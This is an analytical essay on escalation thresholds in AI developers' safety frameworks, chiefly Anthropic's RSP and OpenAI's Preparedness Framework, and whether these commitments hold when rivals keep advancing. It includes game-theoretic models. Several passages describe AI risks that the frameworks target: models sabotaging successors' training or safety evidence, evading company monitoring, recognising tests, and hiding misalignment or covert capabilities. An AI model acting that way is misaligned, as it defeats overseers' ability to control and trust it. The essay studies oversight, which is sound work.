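# Escalation thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, and whether they hold when rivals keep advancing

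## What an escalation threshold is and what it would mean for one to bind

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Chinese companies' models are some months behind theirs. Since 2023, many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risk from their most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

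The core of a framework is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will have Y in place before going on. X is the escalation threshold, a stated level of model capability or use. Y is a set of safeguards, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Some developers have added a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release until the required safeguards exist. Competition makes such a promise hard to keep, because a developer that keeps it loses time to developers that never made one or broke theirs.

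The founding text is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests models for dangerous abilities. A week earlier, Anthropic (2023) had put the first such policy into effect, crediting ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the underlying framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. These frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though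 a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

### The five parts of a threshold

A working threshold consists of a threat, a capability level, a test, a required response and a person who decides. The example developers have worked on most, a model that helps people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, can illustrate all five parts.

The threat is an account of how the harm would come about. In METR's version, someone with enough biological expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon today and perhaps start a pandemic. Most would-be attackers lack that expertise, and a model that walked them through laboratory protocols would supply it. They could get this help through the developer's own product, or by stealing the weights and running the model without its restrictions. Attackers may already be trying the first route. *Anthropic says it blocked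 possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development.

The capability level sets how much help a model can give before it crosses the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set the level at a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It defined catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the level by whom the model can help. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy such a weapon.

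In the 2023 version, the level referred to what the model could do with its safety training removed. Anthropic reasoned that anyone with the weights could almost certainly undo a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training it. A model capable of giving dangerous help therefore counted as dangerous even if it refused every request.

A threshold also comes with a test and a timetable for running it. Anthropic's original timetable called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. The company designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a buffer of about sixfold in effective compute below the level it considered dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the trigger would be tested again after at most a fourfold increase, so in principle training would never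 carry it past the dangerous level unnoticed.

All of this depends on the test measuring the right thing, and in biology that has proved hard. By February 2026, Anthropic wrote, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not make a strong case that the risk was high, either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. It called this a "zone of ambiguity", and said that in such cases it had added the safeguards as a precaution. (It had already given up the fixed sixfold buffer in 2024, on the grounds that the science of testing was too immature to say how wide a buffer should be.)

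The fourth part is the required response. For the bioweapon example METR asked for two things: users must be unable to get the model's help with weapons, and security must be good enough that nobody can steal the weights. A developer that could not ensure the first would have to refrain from using the model even internally. One that could not ensure the second would have to lock the weights down as well as it could and avoid building more models of that kind until its security improved. Anthropic turned this into a procedure for the moment when a test triggers:

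- If the security measures for the next level already exist, activate them and continue training.
- If they do not, pause training and find out whether the test was too cautious. If it was, write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model really is close to the next level of risk, do not resume until the company has defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model has already passed that level, lock down the weights immediately and convene senior executives, who decide whether the danger merits deleting them.

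Finally, somebody has to decide what the test result means. In 2023 Anthropic gave its board the power to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company kept its commitments. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and that officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the training or release plans that follow from it. This may not matter much when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous, the outcome depends on the judgment of people who also answer for the company's competitive position.

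### What the authors of 2023 expected

METR thought that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual. It hoped to attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since both could agree to stop if dangerous abilities appeared. But it also wrote that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". That sentence is from a paragraph METR revised a month after publication, because readers had worried that it was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation. METR saw the policies as a first step that companies could take quickly, and as practice for later audits, laws and international enforcement.

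Anthropic predicted that its next set of safeguards would be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two, and committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. As Anthropic described its original reasoning, some of the later safeguards (such as protection against misuse by states) would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate. So from the beginning the plan depended on governments acting before models reached the later thresholds. In 2026 the company said that governments had moved slowly.

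METR also acknowledged that the policies could fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It suggested an exception for this case. A developer could keep scaling up its models if it believed that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments towards immediate limits on everyone, including itself, and tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

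Anthropic's first policy included a narrower exception. The company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI itself would help in the defense. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards would not seem to qualify. METR's exception could cover such a rival, but companies would be reluctant to use it, since few executives would want to tell a regulator that their product posed an immediate catastrophic risk. The weakness is that the developer itself judges whether it has exhausted the alternatives.

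### Three strengths of binding

A threshold binds when it changes what a developer does in a way that disadvantages the developer. If a company would have installed a misuse filter anyway to reassure customers, its threshold did not bind, even if the company fully complied with it. Thresholds can also bind to different degrees, and evidence that one binds weakly is not evidence that it binds strongly.

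In the weakest case, the developer adds safeguards and otherwise carries on. Anthropic activated stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, and later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released new models with additional safeguards that year, after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, counts Anthropic's aggressive biology filters among the choices that came at substantial cost to the company.

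A stronger threshold makes the developer delay the release of a model it has already built, or restrict it to selected customers. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

In the strongest case, the developer slows or stops training itself. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported the same week that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay illustrates this third strength, but it is weak evidence that thresholds bind, because the company presented it as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety and did not attribute it to a model reaching a named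 threshold. The delay is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A unilateral commitment holds whatever rivals do. Anthropic's original pause commitment was unilateral, and the company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as one that Anthropic was "unilaterally adopting". A conditional commitment holds only if rivals do the same, or only while the developer is ahead. For example, since removing its pause commitment in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

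A developer can also choose whether to measure absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total danger that a model poses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) addressed absolute risk by committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to a world where rivals' models already exist. A developer is considering marginal risk if it justifies releasing a model that could help with a weapon on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives the same help.

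The two measures can differ widely. In an invented example, five developers each offer an equally capable model with no safeguards, and together the models raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by one percentage point. If any one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use the other four and the chance would hardly change. Each developer could truthfully say that its marginal risk was close to zero, even though the five together had added the full percentage point. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not count other companies' language models as part of the baseline, since the danger from those models did not make the danger from its own acceptable. Its 2026 policy allows arguments from marginal risk, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly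 approve the risk report.

### The cost of stopping alone

The marginal view has some merit, because a developer that stops alone may give up its position without removing the danger. Safeguards take staff, computing power and time. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and leads can be that short. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

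Anthropic now argues in its own case that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument deserves some caution because it is also convenient for any company that would rather not stop.

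Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires international coordination. On this view, even if a company kept to its threshold, the delay would be too short. Lifland still favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating.

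Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to think that restraint disadvantages a developer less than it seems to. A company known for a responsible practice attracts recruits, and when those recruits tell the companies they turned down why, those companies become interested in the practice too. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the effect is strong, a developer that holds back can lead some of its rivals to do the same. This seems more plausible for a filter or a published risk report, which a rival can copy easily, than for a long halt in training.

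No single kind of evidence can settle whether thresholds hold when rivals keep advancing. The frameworks show what developers promised and what exceptions they allowed themselves, but not whether they will keep those promises. Game theory can show when holding back alone is rational for given payoffs, though the real payoffs are uncertain. What developers did when a model reached a threshold is more direct evidence, but there are few cases, the companies themselves report most of the facts, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the threshold. Successive versions of a framework show whether a threshold changed as models approached it, but a company may change a threshold because it has learned something, so the timing and direction of the changes matter. Experiments and other industries offer many more cases of restraint among competitors, though none is quite like this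 one. Proposals for agreements and laws are mostly untried, but they can show how the incentives would have to change before a developer could stop without just losing its place to a rival.

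## What the published frameworks say about triggers, responses and rivals

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its RSP, which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026. In September, OpenAI still used the framework's categories to classify a new model, Astra. The two policies differ most in what they allow when a rival keeps advancing.

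| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage; automated research | A "High" or "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement |
| What must follow? | At least today's protections against weapons misuse; regular risk reports; work towards published safety goals | At High, stronger security and, for weapons and cyberattacks, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
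| Does it cover training? | Risk reports must justify training as well as release, but Anthropic promises to delay training only in certain competitive situations | At High, only through security controls. At Critical, fully |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
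| What if rivals do less? | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it meets four conditions |

Other developers' 2025 frameworks have the same basic structure. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas including misuse and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company wants a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before general release. Meta's February 2025 framework identifies catastrophic outcomes, then considers what a model would contribute to them. If the model would help significantly, Meta holds it back until safeguards reduce the risk. If the model would make a catastrophe possible and no safeguard would be enough, Meta stops development. The August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead sets numerical limits on how a finished model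 may behave.

### What sets off a response

OpenAI tracks capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", on roughly the same scale as the catastrophes in Anthropic's first policy. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can run the whole process of making a biological threat by itself once connected to the right equipment.

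In cybersecurity, a model rated High can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person's help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

The required response depends on the area as well as the level. If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. If it is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use, because a model that could get around the company's monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. For a High rating in self-improvement, the framework requires only stronger security. By November 2026 OpenAI was describing a broader practice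 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse at release.

OpenAI's strongest commitment is to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, this would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down a standard. But a separate rule requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI would also have to meet the standard, though it would be the judge of both. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that Astra might already be at Critical,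 and the framework had not yet been updated. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification.

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Besides the bioweapons threshold for people with basic training, it has one for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

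Another threshold concerns how people use a model as well as what it can do. A model crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has enough capacity for independent action and deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic thinks this is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. So a developer could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

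For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. When a model can help with novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, extended to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry protect such a model well enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse it. It says this would probably require security at around level four of the five defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic uses this recommendation to guide its planning but does not promise to meet it.

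### The automated AI research threshold in detail

Anthropic's threshold for automated research matters most here, because its promises to delay depend on it. The threshold broadly covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security or the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits current systems best and is easier to measure. Faster AI research could also make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

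Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would qualify. Because of this allowance, models would cross the threshold before replacing the staff saved any money.

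But the requirement to replace everyone delays the trigger. If models could do everything except choose research directions, Anthropic would still need some people to do that. This test would not be met, even if the remaining staff got far more done.

The threshold therefore has an alternative test based on speed. It requires that Anthropic see or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

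"Twice the rate" is a stricter condition than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency (the same result from a third of the computation). Multiplied together, these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

- normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
- year at twice the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

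At the normal rate, effective scale doubles about every 3.8 months, and at twice the rate it doubles about every 1.9 months.

If computing power kept growing threefold a year, automated research would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Better algorithms would have to supply a 27-fold gain in one year, which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic similarly says that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments.

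Deciding what caused the progress leaves more room for judgment. Suppose computing power grew ninefold in a year because the company spent more, and algorithms also improved ninefold. The total would again be 81-fold, but only half of the extra progress, on a logarithmic scale, would come from better research. Anthropic would then have to decide whether automation was a substantial cause, and either answer would be reasonable.

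The current version also covers the case where progress stays at its usual pace only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, progress might have fallen to threefold a year without the tools but stayed at ninefold with them. The tools would then have doubled the rate, since ninefold is two years of threefold progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the trend might well hold steady if the slowdown and the acceleration continued to offset each other, and the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. This makes sense if the slowdown lasts. If it came from something temporary, such as a chip shortage, progress could jump once the shortage ended, and by then the company would already have automated much of its research.

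OpenAI sets a later trigger than Anthropic for what seems to be the same danger. Its self-improvement category reaches Critical when there is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation every four weeks. Confirming that pace for three months would take the company through about three more generations. The two companies measure different things, but as a rough comparison, fitting five of Anthropic's normal years of progress into one would be a 59,000-fold scaleup (9 multiplied by itself five times), against the 81-fold scaleup that Anthropic requires. A superhuman agent might well appear sooner and trigger OpenAI's response earlier, but the framework does not specify how to test for one.

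When a model crosses Anthropic's threshold, the company classifies it as "highly capable". It must then get an outside review of any risk report on the model whose public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The classification also activates most of its promises about competitors. Other measures listed under this threshold are already under way:

- unconventional research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
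- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave;
- an internal team that can find more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its reward program.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the last of these goals on October 6, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the reward programs it had run on its biological weapons filters that year. Anthropic calls such goals public targets, not hard commitments. They can prompt the company to finish work before a threshold is reached, but they don't require it to stop if the work is late.

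Anthropic's recommendations to the industry at this level are far more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a top-tier state, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. That argument should also cover malicious insiders, even the chief executive. The developer should also argue that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Because AI may by then have produced much of the evidence, the developer should consider whether AI has manipulated it. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee all this alone.

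### Early or late triggers, tests or arguments

An early trigger gives the developer time to prepare, but the developer may take on burdensome safeguards before there is much danger. A late trigger is easier to defend to customers and investors but leaves less time to act. OpenAI compromises by using two levels, High and Critical. Its High level for self-improvement is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what they had in 2024. OpenAI wants its safety and security work to be well advanced by then so that it is ready for Critical. Anthropic has only one level for automated research, although it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

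Developers also have to decide how much margin to leave for capabilities their tests miss. A test shows what a model did with the tools and instructions the testers gave it, and somebody else may later get the model to do more. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, with the best tools available, but it still regards each result as a lower bound on what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the framework, objects that testing should establish an upper bound, which requires a safety margin that OpenAI doesn't mention.

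Suppose a score of 50% on a test indicates a dangerous capability, and better tools typically add 15 points to a model's score after release. A developer that leaves a margin for this improvement would respond at 35%. Without the margin, it would release a model that scored 40% and might find out months later that the model had crossed the threshold.

One advantage of a fixed test score is that outsiders can check it. xAI's 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These limits are clear, but they may not measure the danger well. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of getting a harmful answer, the model would meet the one-in-20 limit, yet an attacker who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

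OpenAI combines the two approaches. It sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance, and then its Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies. Anthropic relies more on overall judgment and says it cannot specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Relying on judgment lets a company consider evidence that a fixed test would miss, but it also makes it easier for a company under pressure to conclude that its model falls just short of the threshold.

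Even a detailed definition can leave a lot open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level in biology could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them. The High level in cybersecurity requires automation, so a model that made human hackers many times more productive might not reach it.

Both companies also leave open what safeguards would be sufficient. Anthropic used to list specific controls for each level. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what such an argument involves. Its case on misaligned models has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment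 that nobody has noticed. The report also discusses ways the argument could be wrong. For instance, the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Unlike a checklist of controls, this gives critics specific claims to attack, but someone still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the whole arrangement depends on trust, because the standard is so flexible and Anthropic can change the policy at any time. On this reading, the policy is a plan of action with little in it that would bind the company. That seems right about a pause, but perhaps too harsh on the risk reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months and could find embarrassing.

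The criticism applies to OpenAI too. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that this phrase would fit any level of danger. OpenAI does give examples of acceptable evidence. For misuse, it could show that users can't get around the model's refusals, that monitoring catches misuse before it does too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. One of these may be enough, and the framework does not say how certain the company has to be.

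Much therefore depends on who judges. At OpenAI, company leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, makes all the final decisions and can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision, but this power is a check only if directors are willing to overrule management shortly before a major release. Anthropic says that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, it has promised a full outside review only for reports that cover a highly capable model and have significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

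A broader comparison suggests that these weaknesses are common. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies had not stated a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or the level of capability at which they would pause development. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. They also mostly measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

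### What each developer may do when a rival does less

OpenAI's rival clause concerns safeguards. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in the same area of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
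3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, lists these conditions but mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. That difference could matter because OpenAI would find it hard to rigorously confirm what safeguards a competitor has on an unreleased model.

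The framework also lets rivals influence decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, OpenAI tells it to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including dangerous models from other companies and the public evidence about their safeguards. That passage doesn't mention the four conditions. A lax competitor could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements. OpenAI may not intend this, but the wording doesn't clearly prevent it.

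Rivals have less influence on OpenAI's triggers. For its High level in biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021, before there were capable chatbots. Because that baseline is fixed, competitors' releases don't affect whether OpenAI's model crosses the threshold. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, comparing a team's options with those it would have if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

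Meta's 2025 framework lacked this protection. Its highest level applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could guide the same attack, Meta's equally capable model would arguably not meet that test, so Meta would have no duty to stop development. Meta's lower level, for significant help, might still apply, but it only required the company to hold back the release until it had reduced the risk.

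Google DeepMind also compares its models with those already widely available when it considers how much danger a release would add. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It argued that one company's precautions benefit society much less if others don't take them. This is probably true of security in particular, since someone trying to steal a model's weights can target the company with the weakest security. But Google DeepMind didn't say how many others would have to take part, or what it would do if they didn't.

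Anthropic sets out its commitments about competitors in an appendix to the policy, which covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** Here its promise to delay while it has a significant lead applies. The delay covers development as well as release, and ends sooner if Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **All close competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can.
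- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** The safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix contains no promise for the situation people worry about most, in which a capable competitor with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead, and not all of its close competitors are demonstrably careful, so a single careless company is enough to release it from any commitment to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. This may well be sincere, but it leaves the decision entirely to the company.

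The promise can also expire partway through a delay. Suppose Anthropic crosses the threshold in January believing it has a six-month lead, and pauses to work on its safeguards. In April it learns that a rival is only a few weeks behind. It would then be free to resume, even if it still can't make the strong argument it lacked in January. If leads are as short as Amodei estimates, a promise that depends on a significant lead may rarely apply, and then only briefly.

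The two companies also treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it may lower its own safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't tell. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it has no commitment to delay without that evidence. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment. Because companies keep most of their plans and many of their safeguards secret, this difference could matter more than much of the other wording.

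Anthropic's policy has stricter rules on disclosure. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its risk report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. METR proposed a similar exception in 2023, but with a direct warning to the authorities instead of a published report.

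### How marginal standards can lower one another

A company that relies on marginal risk compares its model with those others have already released, and its own release then becomes part of the next company's baseline. Suppose three developers follow a rule that a new model may let through at most 10% more dangerous requests than the comparable model on the market with the weakest safeguards. At the start, that model lets through 10 in every 1,000.

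| Release | Dangerous requests let through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.0 |
| First developer | 11.0 |
| Second developer | 12.1 |
| Third developer | 13.3 |
| After eight releases in all | 21.4 |

After eight releases the figure has more than doubled (10 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 21.4), and every developer has followed its rule every time.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If all three developers always measured against the original 10, none could go above 11. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed dates in some of their triggers and could do the same for safeguards. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. By 2030, a company still comparing against the tools of 2021 might have to block help that anyone could get elsewhere for free.

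OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival would also prevent this particular slide if all three developers adopted it. None could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would need a weaker rival to justify doing so. Only an outsider could start the slide. If a fourth company released an equally capable model that let through 200 dangerous requests in 1,000, the other three could in principle go from letting through 10 to letting through any number below 200. Only the condition about overall risk would then limit them, and each could argue that attackers would use the fourth company's model anyway.

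That argument is weaker when several companies make it at once. If only one company has a poorly safeguarded model, a government can remove most of the danger by making that company fix it. Once the other three have relaxed their safeguards, fixing that model still leaves attackers with three alternatives. If the first company did improve its safeguards, OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective should make the others tighten theirs again, but only if they keep checking. If the first company had published its model's weights, a fix would not help, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

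There is still a good case for having such clauses. Safeguards can hinder legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a filter wrongly blocks. If a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, the safeguards hinder these users while protecting almost nobody. And a company under enough pressure may lower its safeguards whether or not its framework allows it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports OpenAI's clause partly for this reason, since a recognized procedure could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. The commentary is skeptical that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rivals, but argues that a public promise with supporting information is better than none.

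The case for relaxing a safeguard because rivals lack it is stronger for a filter than for a halt in training. A company can loosen a filter when a rival makes it pointless and restore it later fairly easily. But a model that automates AI research could create dangers that no existing model poses, and little can be inferred from a rival's weak safeguards today about how much risk those dangers would add. OpenAI nevertheless applies its rival clause to Critical capabilities as well as High ones, including self-improvement, where the required response may be to stop.

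## What game theory says about a lab that holds back alone

Rival clauses exist because the value of one developer's restraint depends on what the others do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", and game theory is the usual tool for studying such problems. Its simplest models can't predict what a real company will do, and are useful mainly for showing which facts a lab would need to know about its rivals.

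Suppose two labs each have a model that has just reached a threshold. Each must pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, because an unrestrained race is dangerous for everyone. A lab that pauses alone gets 0. The remaining payoff, for a lab that continues while its rival pauses, determines what kind of game this is.

| The lab's choice | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
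|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if racing alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, if racing alone is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two labs each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, while a lab that continues alone gets 4 and its paused rival gets 0. Each lab does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1, though both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a threshold that relies on goodwill fails in it. A promise to pause if the rival does also fails, because even a lab that feels sure its rival will pause gains a point by breaking the promise. The threshold would bind only if continuing carried a penalty larger than that point, such as a fine or later retaliation.

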